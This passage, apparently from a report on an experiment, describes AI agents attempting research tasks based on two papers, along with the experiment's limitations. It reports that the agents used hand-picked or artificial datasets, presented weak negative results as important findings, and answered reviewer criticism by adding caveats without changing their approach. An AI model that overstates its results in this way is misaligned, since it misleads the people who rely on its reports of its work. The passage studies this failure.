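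The agents handled all the engineering and proposed approaches much like those in the papers. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways on one of the papers.

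The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so the result may be out of date.

Even if newer models fail in the same way, that would not be evidence of a ceiling at the human level, because human researchers had already made progress on both questions and the agents were still below that level. The agents may have been worse at research than at mathematics because feedback on research is slow, and experts may need months to decide whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Slow feedback would slow a machine's improvement both below and above the human level.
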